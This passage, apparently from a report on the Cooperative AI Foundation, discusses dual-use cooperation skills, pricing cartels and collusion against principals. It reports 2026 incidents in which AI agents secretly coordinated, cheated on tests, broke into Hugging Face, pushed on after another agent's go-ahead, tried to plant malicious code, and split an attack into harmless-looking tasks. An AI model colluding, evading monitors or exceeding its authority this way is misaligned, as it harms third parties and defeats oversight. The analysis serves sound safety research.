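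The hypothesis may still be true as a broad tendency, but it gives CAIF little help with individual grants. This is because a grant usually advances one skill, and the developers who adopt that skill first may be the only ones to have it for a while.

### Differential progress

The Cooperative AI Foundation's policy of differential progress favours broadly beneficial skills over dual-use ones. This standard is relative, so it doesn't rule out work with some harmful uses, but funders have to compare the benefits with the harms. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) applies the same idea to theory of mind and suggests focusing on tools that are especially useful for honest communication, such as trusted mediators and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed.

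Dafoe and colleagues proposed several skills and tools that might favour cooperation. One is cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that an agent loses nothing by sending. They reasoned that an agent can ignore such messages if listening doesn't benefit it. This protects an agent that notices it is losing out, but a good liar would try to keep it from noticing.

Contracts look more promising. Dafoe and colleagues asked whether commitments that need everyone's consent might favour cooperation more than commitments one agent can make alone. In the threat example, a rule that only jointly agreed commitments are binding would stop the extortion, because B would never agree to let A bind itself to the threat. The rule is harder to apply when an agent has other ways to bind itself or can force the other side to consent. A could also sign a contract with a third party against B. Still, contracts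 produced the most cooperation in *CoopEval*, so they may be more effective as well as safer.

Reputation is harder to judge. Hammond and colleagues favour giving each AI agent a unique identifier, so that others can check its record and it can't escape a bad one by taking a new name. They admit that an agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but say this may often be less viable because the agent would have to absorb the losses from carrying them out and escape punishment.

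In the threat example, however, A loses only 1 by punishing a target that refuses, and gets 4 from the next one that gives in. Building such a reputation would quickly make up for that loss unless someone punished A. Identifiers would help with this too, since nobody can punish an agent they can't identify. But somebody still has to do the punishing, and the monitoring needed to keep the records raises privacy problems, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge.

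Another candidate is the *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. Hammond and colleagues cite a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer that principals can sometimes achieve this by giving their agents objectives that differ from their own. For example, A and B could agree to have their agents bargain exactly as before, but with any destruction replaced by a harmless simulation. If the agents would have ended at −1, −6, their principals now get 0, 0. B still pays 4 whenever it would have paid before, so the arrangement prevents the destruction but not the extortion. It works only if both principals can commit to it.

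### Measuring the difference

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) needs a way to recognise differential progress in order to fund it. In March 2022 it hosted a seminar on this problem by Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin, a PhD student. They argued that CAIF should focus on skills that "robustly lead to improvements in social welfare", and that it would need a rigorous definition and measure to know whether it was succeeding. They described what they presented on this as "early-stage work".

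The two running examples show why measurement is difficult. In the reservoir dilemma, the ability to commit raises the companies' combined payoff from 2 to 6. In the threat example, it lowers the combined payoff from 0 to −7 if both agents commit without seeing the other's commitment. If researchers test the ability on a mixture of the two games, it will raise the average combined payoff only when more than 7/11 of the games, about 64%, are reservoir dilemmas. The result therefore depends on the mixture the researchers choose, and nobody knows what mixture AI agents will meet in the world.

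A combined payoff can also hide the harm. When only A can commit, B loses 4 and A gains 4, so the total stays at 0 and the extortion looks harmless. A stricter test could require that a skill never makes anyone worse off in any environment, but very few skills would pass. Any workable measure has to lie between these two, and choosing one means judging how much harm to one party is acceptable for a given gain to others.

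Hammond and colleagues say they tried to focus on directions that advance beneficial uses more than harmful ones, but they acknowledge that it will not generally be possible to separate the two entirely. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) reports that Lewis Hammond told participants to consider "dual-use and backfire risks" when choosing projects, and recommended work on multi-agent evaluations, on detecting and preventing collusion, and on agentic inequality. Evaluations and collusion detection mainly help people see what agents are doing, so they are less likely than negotiation training to make an agent better at extortion.

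### Speeding up AI in general

Research on cooperation could also do harm by making AI systems more capable generally. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects of safety research *capabilities externalities*. They consider cooperative AI worth working on, but say that work to make agents better at games where everyone can gain should keep these externalities within limits.

To check this, they recommend that researchers measure both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves general performance, for instance on standard image recognition or game-playing tests. If the safety score rises only because the model has become more capable overall, the method has not clearly made anything safer. For example, they say that training models on user preferences may largely amount to making them smarter, because users prefer smarter models.

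By this standard, some of CAIF's portfolio probably does better than the rest. An agent that reasons better about what others believe and want will probably also be better at persuasion, planning and most office work. Contracts, mediators and identifiers are mostly outside the model, so they should add less to its general ability, though they may make agents more useful and encourage companies to deploy more of them. Some researchers might object that they need more capable agents to study advanced forms of cooperation. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer this kind of objection by saying that others will build the capabilities anyway, and safety researchers can use them once they exist.

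CAIF's grants are tiny compared with what AI companies spend on making their models more capable, so this worry is less serious than the one about coercion. A coercive technique that takes few resources to use could spread widely if nobody else was working on it, and CAIF deliberately looks for areas where few others work.

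## Cooperation against human interests and the move toward multi-agent risk

Cooperation benefits the agents that cooperate, but it can hurt people outside the arrangement. Suppose two sellers of the same product each let an AI agent set the price. Competition has pushed the price down to 10, the cost of supplying each unit, and buyers take 100 units. Both agents then raise the price to 14, and sales fall linearly to 70.

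The sellers used to make no profit and now make 4 on each of 70 units, or 280 in total. The buyers pay that 280 and also lose the benefit of the 30 units they no longer buy. Those units were worth between 10 and 14 to them, or 12 on average, so each had left them 2 better off, and they lose another 60. Buyers lose 340 and sellers gain 280, a net loss of 60.

Both agents cooperated and served their principals well, but this counts as collusion because they were supposed to compete. The mechanism can be the same one that helped the two companies at the reservoir. Suppose the sellers split the market and earn 140 each per round, and if either undercuts the other, both return to a price of 10 permanently. A seller that undercuts very slightly takes the whole market and earns almost 280 once, then nothing after that. Keeping the price at 14 earns an expected 140/(1 − δ), where δ is again the chance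 of another round. This is at least 280 when δ is one half or more, the same threshold as in the reservoir example.

An agent that has learned to sustain cooperation in repeated games can therefore also sustain a cartel. A test that adds up only the players' payoffs would record the higher price as a gain of 280, so researchers have to include the buyers' payoffs too. Anderson reports that Claude formed illegal cartels in the business simulation Vending Bench Arena. Hammond and colleagues include the German retail petrol market among their case studies of collusion by pricing algorithms. Competition law forbids cartels, but it mostly applies to agreements, and two agents that each learn to match the other's price may never make one.

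People could become outsiders on a much larger scale without any AI plotting against them. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of CAIF's 2025 report, and several others argued this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of those roles, people lose leverage, even if every AI system does what its principal asks. Competition makes it hard for any one company or country to hold back. People with aligned AI could foresee this and use their AI to help stop it, but they would have to act together, which is a cooperation problem of the kind CAIF hopes AI can help with.

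### Collusion against principals

The pricing agents served their sellers' interests, but AI agents could also cooperate against their own principals, which would be more serious. This risk matters especially when developers use one AI to check another, because the check could fail if the systems secretly help each other. Hammond and colleagues note that a growing number of proposals for safer AI implicitly involve several AI systems. For example, one system might review another's work, or two might argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

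Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, has argued that developers can prevent such collusion by design. A plot fails if one participant exposes it, so developers can use many different systems and restrict how they communicate. The argument depends heavily on how independent the systems are. If ten systems each have an independent 20% chance of reporting a plot, the chance that none of them does is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, but if the ten are copies that all make the same choice, it stays at 80%.

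Hammond and colleagues reply that few researchers have tested this. They list the effect of collusion on safety protocols as a subject for research, along with steganography (hiding a message in innocent-looking content). If agents can use steganography well, restricting their communication becomes much harder.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and it intended the agents to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found a way to leave each other messages, divided up work, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly trying to cheat on the tests. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

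Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, conducted an independent investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% took part.

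Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent recognised that its next step was unauthorised and paused, but continued after a different agent told it to go ahead. Others stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting information for the group.

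OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from multi-agent training, in which it lets them talk and delegate work. If so, the agents extended the cooperation they learned in training to settings where OpenAI did not want it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a smaller case the same month. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

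Cooperation between agents was a fairly small part of this incident. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The most serious action was mainly the work of one agent, which tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

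AISI cautions that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI could not yet tell when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

### How CAIF reads the incidents

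Writing for CAIF, Anderson concludes that safety often does not compose, meaning that a group can be unsafe even when its members seem safe. The clearest example is a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group had Claude split a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and give them to other copies of Claude. Each copy saw only its own part, so refusing obviously harmful requests was not enough. Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which individually accept correction can resist it as a group.

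The OpenAI incident is weaker evidence for this conclusion, because many of the agents were already misbehaving individually. Anderson acknowledges that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The high share of agents that joined the attack may therefore partly reflect which agents found the board, and Anderson says it is "not yet clear" how strongly the agents influenced each other. The agent that paused and then carried on suggests that influence mattered in at least one case. Anderson also says there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group, but OpenAI's account, published the same day, describes agents trying to stop the data transfers.

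Some of the usual safeguards were also missing. Anderson says OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring for these tests, while OpenAI says only that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run" on the tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests. Both safeguards work on one agent at a time, so better use of ordinary single-agent safeguards might have prevented most of the damage.

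Working as a group clearly made the agents more capable. Agents used weaknesses that others had found, and OpenAI says pooling their work took them well beyond what one agent might have done alone. Experiments by Anthropic point the other way, at least for finding weaknesses in code. Anderson reports that Anthropic's swarms found about as many as separate agents did when both processed the same amount of text. But Anderson expects real attacks to benefit more from coordination, because attackers can do more before anyone responds and can combine what they find.

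Anderson also warns that copies of a model may go wrong together, either because they persuade each other or because they encounter the same trigger in a shared environment. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model, ideally from a different family, to monitor agents. Drexler's proposal needs the same kind of diversity, which a company that mostly uses its own models may find hard to provide.

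A more speculative prediction is that groups of rogue agents will tend to have ambitious goals. Anderson reasons that an agent with a large goal is less likely to achieve it alone and so has more reason to recruit others. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's agents sought help mostly when they were stuck, but they were only trying to pass a test.

### Why fixing one failure can worsen another

Anderson warns that training agents against any one of collusion, conflict or miscoordination can make the other two worse. Training agents to cooperate less, as a way to prevent collusion, could therefore increase conflict and miscoordination. The table lists three kinds of training that Anderson discusses.

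| How developers train the agents | What it could improve | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|
| To work as subordinates of another agent | Coordination within a team | Collusion, because agents learn to defer to each other |
| With rewards for each agent's contribution to a shared task | Individual effort | Free-riding, false claims of credit and hiding work from teammates |
| In competition with other agents | Resistance to exploitation | Conflict, threats and attempts to gain power over others |

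An agent that has learned to resist exploitation by not letting others divert it from its goal may also be harder for its principal to correct. OpenAI is now building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This should help against a rogue group, but overly distrustful models could also refuse useful cooperation with other people's agents.

Adding a monitor to training does not solve the problem. Anderson argues that if bad behaviour still earns high rewards, the agents will be under pressure to hide it, or even to collude in doing so. Developers would need to test for all three failures after each change in training, but they currently publish few multi-agent tests of any kind.

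### From cooperative intelligence to multi-agent risk

The Cooperative AI Foundation's founding aim of improving "cooperative intelligence" makes more cooperation sound like progress. The foundation used more guarded wording in its 2024 strategy, where it said it sought to "understand and control" cooperation. It explained that it avoided the word "encourage" because cooperation between AI systems might sometimes be undesirable, though it still gave prominence to the benefits.

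In the 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues went further and made collusion one of their three main kinds of failure. They presented this as a difference from earlier research agendas, though Dafoe and colleagues had already discussed harm to outsiders in 2020. Hammond and colleagues also said they "almost entirely neglect" the benefits of advanced multi-agent systems. That is reasonable for a report on risks, but the report then became a basis for CAIF's funding.

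By 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation said its mission was to be able to understand and control how far AI systems cooperate, and that it also wanted AI to improve human cooperation. The word "control" leaves open who decides which cooperation is undesirable, and the buyers and sellers in the pricing example would disagree about that.

CAIF's policy work has a similar emphasis. In September 2026 it published a governance memo based on a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists five areas for action:

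- standard identifiers for agents and registries of models
- tests of how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude
- continuous monitoring, with automatic containment
- reporting of incidents before they spread
- incentives such as liability rules, insurance and procurement standards

Most of these would help people notice and contain bad interactions, though the incentives are also meant to encourage cooperation.

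The largest sum of money has also gone toward multi-agent risk. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and its partners offered up to $10 million in a joint call for research to understand, evaluate and control the risks of large populations of agents that serve different principals. That is two thirds the size of CAIF's founding commitment, although several funders share the cost. Exploratory projects could receive up to $300,000 and larger ones up to $1 million, which is twice the largest award on CAIF's earlier list of grants.

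That list has 12 entries and runs to December 2024. Most are about how agents learn to cooperate, or how to promote or measure cooperation. One funded a contest for agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and another was about how a leading agent could commit to a strategy that makes others cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation mentions defending against deception and coercion in its summary of a project on language models, but it doesn't mention collusion in any of the 12 summaries.

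By contrast, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) highlights one fellow's project on the internal mechanisms that let agents coordinate covertly and another's on using decoy agents to probe for collusion. A third fellow studies when the safety of individual agents carries over to a group. The comparison is imperfect because students choosing a thesis topic may follow new ideas faster than established laboratories do.

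The Cooperative AI Foundation has added a large programme on risk while continuing its earlier work on cooperation. At least three of the 14 new fellows work on consensus-building, deliberation or democracy, about as many as work on collusion and group safety. The foundation's recent posts cover a workshop on AI for democracy, AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, and ways to get language model agents to cooperate rationally.

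### Why the emphasis changed

In its 2024 strategy, CAIF gives the collusion objection as a reason for choosing the word "control", but it does not say which critics or findings prompted the change of wording.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also cited the faster arrival of agents when it advertised for a chief executive in 2026, writing that its activities, research priorities and even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might need to evolve. It had started to speak of control two years earlier, so faster progress probably explains the urgency of the recent work better than it explains the original change.

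Funders' interests plausibly influenced the move toward multi-agent risk, but no published document gives them as a reason. Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency had each published a paper that helped inspire the joint call, and partners naturally favour work close to their own. However, CAIF's report on multi-agent risks came out more than a year before the call. CAIF's original funder was interested in catastrophic conflict from early on, so that interest is a poor explanation for a later change. The new chief executive's duties include building a "diversified funding base", so funders may have more influence on what CAIF does next.

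Another duty was to articulate a compelling theory of change. Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, announced on 8 September that Brigit Goebelbecker would take up the post in October. She had spent two years working on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute. Gillian Hadfield, who chairs the trustees, welcomed the appointment and stressed the need for AI that achieves "cooperation with and for humans".
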